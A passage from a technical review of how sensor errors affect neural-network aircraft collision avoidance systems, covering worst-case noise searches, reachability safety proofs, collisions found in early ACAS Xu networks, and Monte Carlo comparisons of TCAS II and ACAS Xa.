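A constant error could mislead the controller for that long. For example, an intruder might be 20,000 ft away on a parallel, opposite course that will pass 600 ft to the right. Its true bearing is 1.7 degrees to the right, but a constant error of 5 degrees to the left makes it appear 3.3 degrees to the left. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder appears on the wrong side until the range falls to about 6,900 ft. At a closing speed of 1,300 ft per second, that takes ten seconds, or about ten decisions in a row. Independent errors of the same size would instead make the intruder appear to switch back and forth between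 sides.

These figures illustrate the difference between the two types of error and aren't collision rates. Many paths can lead to an NMAC, and the total risk from random noise includes all of them. The constant error also has to push the network towards the wrong advisory at each step. The published tables give the size of the errors on the worst paths but not their direction, so they don't show whether a constant bearing error of 5 degrees would cause one of these collisions.

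Krish and colleagues don't model a tracker, which would reduce the independent errors but not the constant one. The errors that remain after filtering tend to last several seconds, because each estimate keeps part of the previous one. The first row of the table is therefore too optimistic for a filtered bearing, even if its standard deviation is 2 degrees.

An attacker who forges position data could choose the errors deliberately, and Krish and colleagues mention satellite-navigation spoofing as one use for their results. To follow one of their paths, the attacker would have to know where both aircraft really are, predict the network's advisories, and adjust the false data every second. The false positions would also have to form a track that the tracker accepts. Checks on bearing might help defend against such an attack, since bearing is the most sensitive input.

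*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) models the same kind of noisy step but assumes that the perturbations follow a known probability distribution, so it can study how likely a system is to remain safe as well as whether it always does. As with the probabilistic tests of single decisions, the answer depends on the assumed distribution. A worst-case bound, by contrast, applies to random, constant and deliberate errors, as long as none of them exceeds it.

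### What the search guarantees

For one final collision state, the bound guarantees that no series of smaller errors can lead there from a safe start, to within the 0.01% tolerance of the binary search. This tolerance doesn't build up over a long flight, because the bound is the largest error in the series, not the sum of the errors. Krish and colleagues state the tolerance in the published version of their paper.

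The guarantee also assumes a flight model in which the next state follows exactly from the present state and the advisory, so it doesn't cover an intruder that manoeuvres unpredictably or an ownship that responds late. It doesn't cover speed errors either, although a tracker that infers speed from successive positions will produce them.

The figure of 0.63% has no such guarantee, because it is the lowest result from a sample of collision states. An untested position or heading between the sampled ones might need less noise, since the scores can change abruptly from one collision state to the next. The Bayesian search often settled on a case at 0.65% instead of the one at 0.63%, because the lower value lay in a region where the scores jump. The 0.63% figure is therefore safest to treat as an upper limit on the true minimum, even though the paper says at one point that no smaller amount of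 noise will lead to a collision.

Across all permitted speeds, the smallest noise that leads to a collision is zero, because Bak and Tran found collisions in the early-prototype networks even when the sensors were perfect. The 0.63% result applies to encounters that take place at the chosen speeds and are safe when the inputs are exact.

Even a guaranteed bound of 0.63%, or about 2.3 degrees of bearing, would be hard to use with some sensors. The raw TCAS bearing error modelled earlier would exceed 2.3 degrees in about 82% of readings. With radar that only just meets the DO-366 standard, about 4% of readings would exceed it. Normal bearing errors from the radar in the flight test would almost never exceed it. Relative heading could still be a problem, because it depends on an estimate of the intruder's velocity.

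### The same errors under continuous control

Krish and colleagues also tested a controller that guides one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with another, the lead. The original controller can set the rudder and throttle to any value in their ranges. Since the search needs a fixed list of actions, they trained a second version that chooses from 16 combinations of four rudder settings and four throttle settings.

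They ran the search from 16 starting points 500 ft from the lead aircraft and counted a separation below 150 ft as a collision. The smallest noise bound that led to a collision was about 7.2% of the input range, which allows errors of up to 72 ft in the relative positions. As with the collision avoidance networks, starting positions close to a tail chase tolerated the most noise.

They then gave the same false readings to the original controller. The aircraft came close to the 150 ft limit, but none of the trials ended in a collision. Krish and colleagues think the coarse steps in rudder and throttle made the two controllers behave differently, and expect that finer steps would make them behave more alike.

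The search chose errors that exploit the 16-action controller, so this result doesn't show that continuous control is safer. A search designed for the continuous controller might have found other errors that work against it. A reviewer suggested measuring how much noise it takes to cause a collision with the continuous controller, but the paper doesn't include that measurement.

It does show that a worst-case series of errors can be specific to one controller. The collision avoidance networks already choose from five advisories, so they don't need conversion. But an aircraft doesn't begin or end a turn instantly, so a path that depends on exact turns at every step may not lead to a collision when the aircraft responds more slowly. Other errors chosen for the slower response might still cause one.

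### Comparison with other methods

Exact search can find weaknesses that heuristic attacks miss. Krish and colleagues compared their exact search with three heuristic attacks on a standard test problem, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They used 50 trials for which the exact search had already found a failure at 1.6% noise.

| Attack | Lowest noise with any success | Noise for success in every trial |
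|---|---|---|
| MDP Attack, which trains a second network to choose the errors | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack, which plans when to add errors | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack, which adds errors when the controller strongly prefers one action | 14.7% | 23.9% |

An engineer who relied on either of the last two attacks would conclude that the controller tolerates about eight times as much noise as it does. The best attack came very close to the exact answer, but only the exact search could show this. This comparison doesn't include the aircraft networks.

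*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) had already used a related search for controllers with a fixed list of actions. Its method gives a lower limit on the total reward a controller earns when every input contains an error up to a given size. It first adds random noise to the input many times and averages the network's scores, which makes them change more gradually. The guarantee applies to this averaged controller, not the original network, and holds only with a chosen level of confidence because it relies on random sampling. The method of Krish and colleagues suits NMACs better because it examines the original network and looks for a specific unsafe event.

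*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) treats control as a game in which one player chooses the actions and the other introduces perturbations up to a fixed size. It proves that certain neural controllers remain safe for an unlimited time, with examples from cars and aircraft. Unlike a forward search, the proof has no time limit, but it assumes a maximum perturbation size and does not find the smallest harmful perturbation.

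By late 2026, no published version of the aircraft search appeared to have added a tracker, speed errors or a manoeuvring intruder. The ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 solver competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, still leave out repeated decisions.

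## Closed-loop proofs and collisions found with perfect sensors

The minimum-noise search starts from one collision at a time, so the lowest noise level it finds depends on which collisions the analyst samples. Reachability analysis follows whole sets of encounter states. If none of these sets includes an NMAC, no flight that the model covers can end in one. Researchers have used this method to prove some collision avoidance networks safe. They have also run it backward and found collisions that the early-prototype networks cause even with perfect sensors.

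### Following a set of states

Julian and Kochenderfer divide the space of encounter states into small boxes called cells, then repeat a short calculation for each second of flight:

1. Mark every cell where an encounter can begin, such as those at the edge of sensor range.
2. For each marked cell, use a verification tool to find every advisory that the network could issue anywhere in the cell.
3. For each of those advisories, work out where the aircraft could be one second later, from any point in the cell and at any permitted acceleration or turn rate.
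4. Mark every cell that overlaps the result, and go back to step 2.

The proof fails if the marked set reaches an NMAC cell and succeeds if the set stops changing before then, because every later second would give the same set. The method also marks the cells at the edge of sensor range at every step, since a new intruder can appear at any time.

Sensor error enters at step 2, where the network sees a larger region than the true cell. For a cell c and errors of up to ε, the possible advisories are:

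A(c) = { best advisory at x + e, for every x in c and every e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε }

Step 3 still moves the aircraft from their true positions. In the earlier example with two turns, the network advises left whenever the intruder's bearing is positive, so a cell with bearings from 2 to 4 degrees produces only a left turn if the sensors are perfect. If bearings can be wrong by 3 degrees, the network's input may be anywhere from −1 to 7 degrees, so the analysis must also include a right turn.

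The error can take a new value every second, so a failed proof may depend on a sequence of errors that no real sensor would produce.

### How a proof can raise a false alarm

The analysis rounds the set outward to whole cells at each step, and the rounding error can build up. Suppose two aircraft are 600 to 700 ft apart vertically and closing at 10 ft per second, and the cells are 100 ft wide. After one second the true separation is 590 to 690 ft. Part of that range falls in the cell from 500 to 600 ft, so the analysis marks the whole cell, and the lowest marked separation drops to 500 ft. It drops another 100 ft every second. After six seconds the analysis has marked separations below 100 ft, although the aircraft are still at least 540 ft apart.

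A cell that contains an advisory boundary adds more error because the analysis assumes the network could issue either advisory from any point in the cell, even if one of them applies only in a corner.

Smaller cells reduce both effects. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, measured the difference with networks based on VerticalCAS. They calculated an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC for encounters starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, with the intruder descending at 90 ft per second. With 340,000 cells the limit was 1.0, which gives no guarantee. With the same networks and flight model, it fell to 0.372 with 2.3 million cells and to 0.0268 with 12 million.

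The size of the region marked as possibly unsafe can also depend on the verification method. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, tested a simulated rover whose position readings could be off by half a metre. A tool that propagates sets marked a region 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the one from their own method, which solves an equation for the worst outcome on a grid. They did not test aircraft collision avoidance.

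### What Julian and Kochenderfer proved

For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 cells and the verification tool ReluVal, which took about five and a half hours of processor time. They limited the proof to intruders in level flight. In the basic case, the ownship responds to each advisory with a fixed acceleration, such as 12.2 ft/s² for a first instruction to climb. Under "clear of conflict" it can accelerate upward or downward at up to 3 ft/s².

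These limits are narrower than those used to build the VerticalCAS table, which allows accelerations of 10.7 ft/s² under "clear of conflict". The table's designers could weight an unlikely acceleration by its probability, but a reachability proof fails if any permitted sequence ends in an NMAC.

In the basic case, the aircraft were at least 390 ft apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation, and the marked set stopped changing 29 seconds later. Julian and Kochenderfer then widened every acceleration range until the proof failed. The proof still held when they extended each range by 5 ft/s² at both ends, but the minimum vertical separation fell to 101 ft, 1 ft outside the NMAC limit. It failed at 6 ft/s², though that failure could be a false alarm.

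The proof also failed when the pilot responded late. Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot follow any advisory from the last three seconds. Suppose the intruder is slightly above and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship climbs past the intruder, so the network switches its advice to a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. Repeated reversals can keep the aircraft close together until an NMAC occurs. Julian and Kochenderfer prevented a second reversal by adding an online cost, a penalty applied to the network's scores during flight. The proof then held despite the three-second delay.

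HorizontalCAS was much harder to verify. Range and bearing gave loose bounds on the aircraft's next position, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained a version of the networks that takes the intruder's forward and sideways distances instead. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft per second and the intruder's at 185. The analysis used 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart if turn rates are exact and the intruder flies straight.

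Relaxing the turn rates in that proof even slightly made an NMAC reachable in the analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts in the underlying table and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often and remained provably safe when either aircraft's turn rate could differ by 0.2 degrees per second. Initial tests with equal speeds failed, partly because of over-approximation. In general, the method can't guarantee safety against an intruder that is as fast and agile as the ownship and free to chase it.

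The proof did not hold with the 5% position errors described earlier, and ReluVal took roughly 100 times as long. Regions with both strong turns existed for every previous advisory, so the analysis could not exclude a series of reversals that ended in an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest a heavier penalty on reversals or another online cost, but tested neither for this case. The safety proof they completed for an uncertain response covers pilot delay in VerticalCAS, not sensor error, although the paper's introduction can give the impression that sensor error is included.

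A 5% error can make an intruder 10,000 ft away appear 500 ft to one side. For an intruder straight ahead, that is about 3 degrees of bearing, well within the normal error of the modelled TCAS antenna. The failed proof doesn't show that 5% errors cause a collision, though, because it produced no specific flight to replay.

### Backward from every collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the 45 early-prototype networks safe over their whole operating range. They made the problem easier with favourable assumptions:

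- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The ownship also keeps a constant speed and turns at exactly the advised rate.
- It follows each advisory at once.
- The sensors have no error.

Their method avoids much of the over-approximation by changing the controller. Before each decision, the program rounds the encounter state to a grid, a step called quantisation. In the first attempt, the grid spacing was 500 ft in position, 1.5 degrees in heading and 100 ft per second in speed. Every state in a grid box then gives the network the same input, so one run determines the advisory for the whole box. The method works for networks of any size because it only needs to run them.

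To step backward, Bak and Tran store each aircraft's velocity as east and north components. A turn at a constant rate then becomes a linear operation, and the earlier state follows exactly from the later one:

s(t − 1) = e^(−A) · s(t)

Here s holds the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and the matrix A depends on the turn rate. The program applies this formula to a whole set of states at once. It then keeps the parts of the earlier set where the network would have issued that turn, and repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart.

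The starting sets have to cover every possible NMAC. Bak and Tran place the intruder at the origin, flying east, which removes duplicates that differ only by rotation. Four position squares, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of heading give 126,720 combinations. Each combination is repeated for five previous advisories and two vertical cases (level flight or a countdown to loss of vertical separation), giving 1,267,200 starting sets.

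If the program finds a path from long range to an NMAC, it replays the starting state with the original networks and no rounding. A collision in the replay is a real fault of the networks under the stated assumptions. If the replay has no collision, the program halves the grid spacing and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded controller is safe or finds a collision in the original controller.

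### The collisions

The first attempt usually found a collision in under a minute. Bak and Tran publish second-by-second data for four flights, all with perfect sensors and the original networks.

| Ownship speed, ft/s | Intruder speed, ft/s | Advisories | Final separation, ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Weak right as soon as the intruder is in range, strong right near the end | 309 |
| 114 | 1,100 | Right turns into the path of an overtaking intruder | 254 |
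| 964 | 1,198 | Right turns until vertical separation is lost | 498.5 |
| 111 | 390 | Weak left for 86 seconds, then strong right | 471 |

In the flight with the 140 ft/s ownship, the published starting state and Bak and Tran's motion model point to a poor choice of turn. The weak right turn carried the ownship in nearly the same direction as the much faster intruder, which caught up with it. Holding a weak left turn from the first alert would have kept the aircraft more than 2,700 ft apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range or an extra "do not turn" advisory might help. Flying straight, however, would still have brought the aircraft within about 490 ft, which is an NMAC.

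The overtaking case is more worrying because the system created the danger. If both aircraft had flown straight, they would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart, but the advisories turned the ownship back towards the intruder's path. Bak and Tran point out that a system can have a good risk ratio because it prevents more collisions than it causes, yet still cause collisions like this one.

The 964 ft/s case is only 1.5 ft inside the horizontal limit for an NMAC. Bak and Tran judge from the flight path that the ownship could have avoided the NMAC if it had not kept turning right in the last few seconds.

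The last flight may show the effect of the break in the angle scale behind the ownship. Over 86 seconds, a weak left turn gradually puts the intruder behind the ownship. The bearing input then jumps from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, although the true bearing changes by only 1.3 degrees. In that second, with the aircraft 4,852 ft apart, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. The NMAC follows 16 seconds later. In the same motion model, continuing the weak left turn would have kept the aircraft about 700 ft apart.

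The change of advisory therefore made the difference between a miss and an NMAC. Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the cause of this change, but they didn't test a network without the jump. In their other three flights, the bearing crosses the same break in the opposite direction and the advisory stays the same.

Random testing would probably have missed the more unusual cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million level encounters without noise, and each batch contained about 17 NMACs. The fastest ownship in any of these NMACs flew at 452 ft per second, but the backward search found a level case at 882 ft per second. In the level cases, the ownship was typically slow and the intruder fast. The published averages show this, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two. With a vertical countdown, only about one batch in 14 contained an NMAC.

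### Speeds with a proof and speeds with a collision

After the full proof failed, Bak and Tran looked for narrower ranges of speed in which the networks might be safe.

| Ownship speed, ft/s | Intruder speed, ft/s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Collisions with the original networks |
| 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Rounded controller proved safe |
| 950–1,000 | 0–1,200 | Level flight proved safe for the rounded controller, collision with a vertical countdown |
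| 200 | 185 | Rounded controller proved safe |

Limiting the intruder's speed instead didn't solve the problem, as the collision with a 390 ft/s intruder shows.

The proofs apply only to a controller that includes the rounding step. An operator could fly such a controller, and Bak and Tran suggest that its similarity to a lookup table might help with certification. But without rounding, the original networks could behave differently between grid points. Rounding also doesn't remove sensitivity to noise, because a small error can move the measured state into the next grid box.

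The program also checks for an NMAC only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,000 ft per second, get 2,000 ft closer between checks, but the NMAC circle is only 1,000 ft across. They could pass through it undetected, so the proof for fast ownships doesn't rule out an NMAC between checks. This doesn't affect the collisions, because the aircraft are inside the limits at the moment of a check.

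Julian and Kochenderfer also calculate positions one second apart, but their HorizontalCAS result still holds between those times. The two aircraft fly at 200 and 185 ft per second, so their separation can change by at most 385 ft between checks. Since it is proven to be at least 1,046 ft at each check, it can't fall below 500 ft in between.

### Why the two results are compatible

One paper reports a safety proof and the other reports collisions, but they analyse different controllers in different conditions.

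| | Julian and Kochenderfer, horizontal proof | Bak and Tran |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 HorizontalCAS networks, 125 hidden units each | 45 early-prototype networks, 300 hidden units each |
| Position inputs | Forward and sideways distance | Range and bearing |
| Operating range | 50,000 ft | 60,760 ft |
| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | 100–1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 185 ft/s | 0–1,200 ft/s |
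| Strong turn | 3.5° per second | 3° per second |

Speed is probably the most important difference. In three of the four published collisions, the intruder flies at least three and a half times as fast as the ownship. The HorizontalCAS proof covers only an intruder slightly slower than the ownship. When Bak and Tran ran their method at the two speeds used in that proof, they proved the rounded early-prototype controller safe too, in about a minute. The HorizontalCAS networks in the proof also have no bearing input, so the jump suspected in the fourth collision can't occur in them, although their relative heading input still has a jump.

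### Other closed-loop studies

Clavière and colleagues cover the time between decisions, which the once-per-second methods leave out. They enclose the aircraft's positions throughout each second in ten successive boxes. Using the sensor range and speeds from the earlier head-on example, they split the intruder's possible entry points and headings into 198,764 cells. They divide any cell that fails into eight smaller ones, up to twice.

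After 12 days of computation, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe for the early-prototype networks at those speeds. The other 9.7% are unproved, and some may be false alarms. The hardest cases were intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, where they proved only about 75% of the states safe.

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues defined ten standard encounters for the same networks, including a head-on approach and several in which one aircraft overtakes the other. Using the NNV tool, they verified that the ownship avoided the intruder in all ten. Each test covered only a small region of starting positions, and the controller ran every two seconds instead of every second. In one encounter they allowed uncertainty in only one direction, because the sets of possible states had split so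 often that the computer ran out of memory. The results are consistent with the collisions Bak and Tran found, which occur at other speeds and angles.

Like the proofs by Julian and Kochenderfer and by Bak and Tran, both of these methods give a yes or no for each set of states, and a single permitted path to an NMAC is enough for a no, however unlikely it is. Katz and colleagues calculate a probability limit instead, working backward from the NMAC cells:

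P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible acceleration, and the inner maximum is over every cell c′ the aircraft could enter with that acceleration. The formula assumes the worst advisory the network could give in the cell and the worst next cell, so the true probability can't be higher.

Their flight model is less favourable than the others. The ownship responds one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after any manoeuvre advisory, and the intruder can climb or descend. The full calculation took about ten days. It proved that the chance of an NMAC was below 6.05% for every starting state 40 seconds before loss of horizontal separation. For two aircraft in level flight, the upper bound was 4.73%.

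These limits are for the worst starting states, so they are a poor guide to the rate in ordinary traffic. The model also has no sensor error, so the networks always receive the true state. The guarantee would no longer apply if an error led to an advisory outside A(c).

### Why the tolerance to noise is zero

The collisions that Bak and Tran found occur even with perfect sensors, so their noise bound is zero and a better antenna or tracker can't prevent them. Preventing them requires a different controller, a narrower range of permitted speeds, or another system that overrides the advisories.

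A noise bound for a set of encounters therefore needs a proof that those encounters are safe without noise. Krish and colleagues' 0.63% figure lacks such a proof, because their ownship's speed lies outside the ranges for which Bak and Tran proved even the rounded controller safe. An encounter that Krish and colleagues didn't sample might end in a collision without any sensor error. Bak and Tran needed only about a minute to check one pair of speeds, so running their method first would be a quick way to find out.

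HorizontalCAS has been proved safe at its fixed speeds without sensor noise. An attempt to prove it safe with 5% noise failed, but didn't find a collision either. The largest error those networks can safely tolerate is unknown.

It is also unclear whether the networks or the original table are at fault for the collisions. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, and the table behind them is not public. A jump in the bearing input would be a problem only for the networks, but a slow ownship facing a very fast intruder might be difficult for the table too.

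## How often noise leads to a near collision, and in which encounters

Analysts estimate how often sensor errors lead to a near midair collision (NMAC) with Monte Carlo simulation, by simulating many encounters with random errors and counting the NMACs. Proofs and worst-case searches can show only that such errors could lead to one.

In a large comparison of TCAS II and ACAS Xa, sensor errors made almost no difference when both aircraft flew straight. When one or both changed their rate of climb or descent shortly before closest approach, sensor errors roughly doubled the number of NMACs that ACAS Xa failed to prevent. With both systems, pilots ignoring advisories had a much larger effect than sensor errors.

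### How a Monte Carlo assessment works

Each run starts with two flight paths that bring the aircraft close together within about a minute. Analysts usually generate these paths from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft meet in a given airspace. Many encounter models are Bayesian networks, which store the probability of each quantity given the values of others, such as the chance of a fast descent at a particular altitude. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (Stroeve, Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), 2023) describes a US model built from 90 days of data from 180 radars, which included 5.8 million encounters.

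For each second of a simulated encounter, a sensor model adds errors to the true positions, the collision avoidance software selects an advisory, and a pilot model determines whether, when and how strongly the aircraft responds. The analyst counts the encounters that end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), then repeats them all without the system to get the risk ratio. To measure the effect of noise, the analyst instead compares runs with and without sensor errors, keeping the system active in both.

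Simulating only close encounters saves a great deal of computing. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022), from the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. Results from such simulations are usually rates per encounter, so an analyst needs to know how often these encounters occur to convert them into rates per flight hour.

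### How many runs are enough

If the true NMAC rate is p and there are N independent runs, the relative error of the estimate is:

√((1 − p) / (pN)) ≈ 1 / √(number of NMACs)

If the true rate is 1 near mid-air collision (NMAC) per 10,000 runs, one million runs produce about 100 NMACs. The standard error is about 10 NMACs, or 10%, so 95% of such experiments would give between roughly 80 and 120.

A standard error of 10% is too large for comparing two similar systems. If one system had 100 NMACs, a system with a 10% lower rate would have about 90, but the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of √(100 + 90), or about 14. Running both systems on the same encounters helps, because they then face the same difficult cases. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as many runs. On the eight-core computer that Stroeve used in 2023, 50,000 runs of ACAS Xa took 20 minutes,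 so 100 million would take about four weeks.

Seeing no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in N runs doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 3/N, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so analysts use 3/N as an upper limit. For 50,000 runs, that limit is 6 per 100,000.

Repeating the same encounter with new sensor errors adds less information than simulating a new encounter. Suppose a million runs consist of 50,000 encounters simulated 20 times each, and 1,000 runs end in an NMAC. The relative error of the estimated NMAC rate is about 3% if those 1,000 runs come from different encounters, but about 14% if they come from 50 encounters that end in an NMAC every time.

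### The table and the networks with noisy sensors

The 2018 study by Julian and colleagues tested the early ACAS Xu table and several sets of networks on 10 million encounters with sensor noise. Besides NMACs, they measured how often the system gave an alert, reversed a turn, or issued a split advisory. A split advisory is a turn, then "clear of conflict", then another turn, which means the system ended the first alert too soon.

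| Controller | NMACs per 10 million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Networks trained without the abrupt penalty | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| Final networks | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

The final networks had 21 fewer NMACs than the table. If each encounter counts equally and the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 54, so these results don't show that the networks are safer. The first set's 374 extra NMACs are far too many to be explained by chance.

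An earlier test with a single large network also appeared to favour the network, with about 191 NMACs against the table's 232 in 1.5 million encounters. The difference is about two standard errors, so it is weak evidence at best.

Much of the final improvement in reversals came from a change in how the training handled online costs. One of these penalties discourages leaving a strong turn too early, but it often failed to change the networks' advisory because the asymmetric loss had widened the gaps between scores. Julian and colleagues then included the online costs when determining which advisory each network should be trained to score best, and reversals fell from 4.4% to 3.1% of encounters.

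All these runs include sensor noise, so they compare controllers under noise but don't measure the effect of the noise itself. The networks in the study have 270 hidden units each, while the public early-prototype networks have 300, so the rates may not apply exactly to the public networks.

### Noise in detect-and-avoid systems

Wu and Lee at NASA measured the effect of noise, but on a rule-based system, DAIDALUS, which helps remote pilots stay "well clear" of other traffic. For aircraft without transponders, well clear means at least 2,200 ft apart horizontally or 450 ft vertically. They combined projected drone missions with 2012 radar recordings of light aircraft to produce more than 72,000 encounters.

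With perfect sensors, DAIDALUS reduced losses of well clear to 7.3% of the number without it. Radar noise at the level of the flight test roughly doubled that figure. Adding a buffer that grows with the tracker's uncertainty brought it back below 10%. With the buffer and the larger errors that the radar standard permits, the figure was 11.2%.

The buffer made the system more cautious, so more encounters triggered alerts and the number of manoeuvres rose by over 20%. A shorter radar range made little difference until it fell from 3 to 2 nautical miles, when losses of well clear rose from 10% to 12%.

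NMACs were also less common with perfect sensors, but the error bars were too wide to rank the noisy cases. The study is therefore good evidence that radar noise reduces the larger safety margin, but much weaker evidence about how many near collisions result.

### TCAS II and ACAS Xa with sensor errors

Stroeve's 2023 study compared TCAS II with a development version of ACAS Xa in encounters that would all end in an NMAC if neither aircraft manoeuvred. The share that still ends in an NMAC is therefore the risk ratio. Both aircraft carry the same system, and both pilots respond to every advisory with standard timing. Stroeve simulated 50,000 encounters of each type, each one once without errors and 20 times with them.

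| How the aircraft move | TCAS II, no errors | TCAS II, with errors | ACAS Xa, no errors | ACAS Xa, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal turns | 204 | 208 | 0 | 5 |
| Changes in vertical rate | 106 | 180 | 72 | 160 |
| Turns and changes in vertical rate | 314 | 393 | 196 | 343 |

*Remaining NMACs per 100,000 encounters.*

Almost all of the increase in the third row comes from altimeter bias, the constant part of the error. With altimeter bias alone, the rates were already 176 for TCAS II and 159 for ACAS Xa. In the last row, adding range and bearing errors lowered the ACAS Xa rate from 404 to 343. Those errors caused some NMACs by changing the advisories but prevented more.

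Stroeve concludes that ACAS Xa can be more sensitive to sensor errors than TCAS II, and suggests that its designers may have tuned it in simulations that left out some of those errors. The evidence for the greater sensitivity is uneven. The ACAS Xa figure of 72 comes from only 36 NMACs in 50,000 runs, so it is consistent with an increase of about 70% to 230%. The range for TCAS II, about 30% to 130%, overlaps this considerably. In the last row, the ranges barely overlap. The change from 0 to 5 in the second row could be chance, because a true rate of up to 6 is consistent with seeing no NMACs in 50,000 runs.

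Stroeve also tested encounters that would pass just outside NMAC limits without any advisory. With turns and changes in vertical rate, ACAS Xa caused 49 NMACs per 100,000 of these encounters and TCAS II caused 34. In the matching row above, which covers encounters that would end in an NMAC without an advisory, ACAS Xa left 50 fewer NMACs than TCAS II. On these figures, ACAS Xa leads to fewer NMACs overall only if the encounters that would pass just outside the limits are less than about 3.4 times as common as those that would end in an NMAC.

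Stroeve drew the speeds, turns and climb rates evenly from fixed ranges instead of from real traffic, so the near-collision rates don't describe any particular airspace. EUROCONTROL's validation, which used European traffic data, found a safety benefit of 16% to 24% for ACAS Xa over TCAS II when pilots follow the advisories.

### Why pilots matter more

Changing the pilot model had a much larger effect than adding sensor errors. These are the results for encounters with both turns and changes in vertical rate, all with sensor errors.

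| Pilot behaviour | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Both always respond, with standard timing | 393 | 343 |
| Both always respond, with varying delay and strength | 463 | 489 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory but usually follows a later one | 761 | 947 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory | 1,950 | 2,110 |
| One pilot never responds | 3,330 | 3,980 |

*Remaining NMACs per 100,000 encounters.*

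Sensor errors added 79 NMACs for TCAS II and 147 for ACAS Xa. Ordinary variation in the pilots' timing added about as many more. Including pilots who might ignore every advisory added more than 1,500 for each system. By comparison, the two systems differ by only 50 in the first row. ACAS Xa does better in that row and worse in all the others, so the ranking of the systems in these encounters depends on the assumed pilot behavior.

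Part of the pilot effect follows from the assumptions. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of ignoring every advisory, both will ignore them in 1% of encounters, which accounts for 1,000 NMACs per 100,000 encounters. The 10% assumption isn't too pessimistic. A worldwide survey of 3,800 pilots suggested that crews don't follow about 11% of advisories, and a study of large US airports found that crews responded to only 62% of initial climb and descent advisories.

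The 2020 study by Stroeve and colleagues shows the same pattern in the level encounter described earlier. Sensor errors alone caused no NMACs in 10,000 runs, which limits the rate to about 0.03%. When each pilot had an 80% chance of responding to each advisory, 0.58% of runs with TCAS II ended in an NMAC, and 1.14% with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa still had the larger average vertical separation, 1,054 ft against 963 ft, but the average is a poor measure of how often aircraft come very close together.

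### Why the usual correction for altimeter errors is too low

Validation studies commonly simulate each encounter once with exact readings, then account for altimeter errors by adding them to the final vertical separation. This assumes that the errors don't change the advisories.

In one encounter with straight flight paths, only the first aircraft's pilot responds to advisories. With one set of sensor errors, TCAS II advises the pilot to level off and climb, and the two aircraft pass with 1,380 ft of vertical separation. With another set, TCAS II advises the pilot to keep descending and then to descend faster, and the separation is only 53 ft. Of the 20 TCAS II runs of this encounter, 13 ended in an NMAC, as did 5 of the 20 with ACAS Xa. Simply adding the two aircraft's altimeter errors to a separation of 1,380 ft would practically never give an NMAC, because the errors have a combined standard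 deviation of about 76 ft.

In encounter types with a meaningful number of near mid-air collisions (NMACs), the usual correction gave rates 5% to 7% lower than direct simulation for TCAS II and 9% to 39% lower for ACAS Xa. The 39% figure comes from turns-only encounters, where ACAS Xa had very few NMACs.

### Searching for the most likely failure

If 1 in 10,000 encounters leads to a near collision, nearly all randomly sampled simulations end safely. Adaptive stress testing directs the simulations towards failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied this method to ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

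The program looks for the most probable sequence of random events that ends in an NMAC. The logarithm of a sequence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its steps:

log P(path) = Σ log P(step)

The program receives this amount as its reward one step at a time, and an infinite penalty if the path ends without an NMAC. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the ACAS X version controls the disturbances indirectly, by choosing seeds for the simulator's random-number generators. Each seed produces a repeatable set of random events.

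This search can rank paths differently from the minimum-noise search. Suppose that bearing errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that two paths lead to an NMAC. The first requires an error of 3 degrees at each of 15 decisions. The second requires one error of 8 degrees and none at the other 14 decisions. The minimum-noise search ranks the first path higher because its largest error is smaller, while adaptive stress testing ranks the second higher because it is about 7,000 times as likely.

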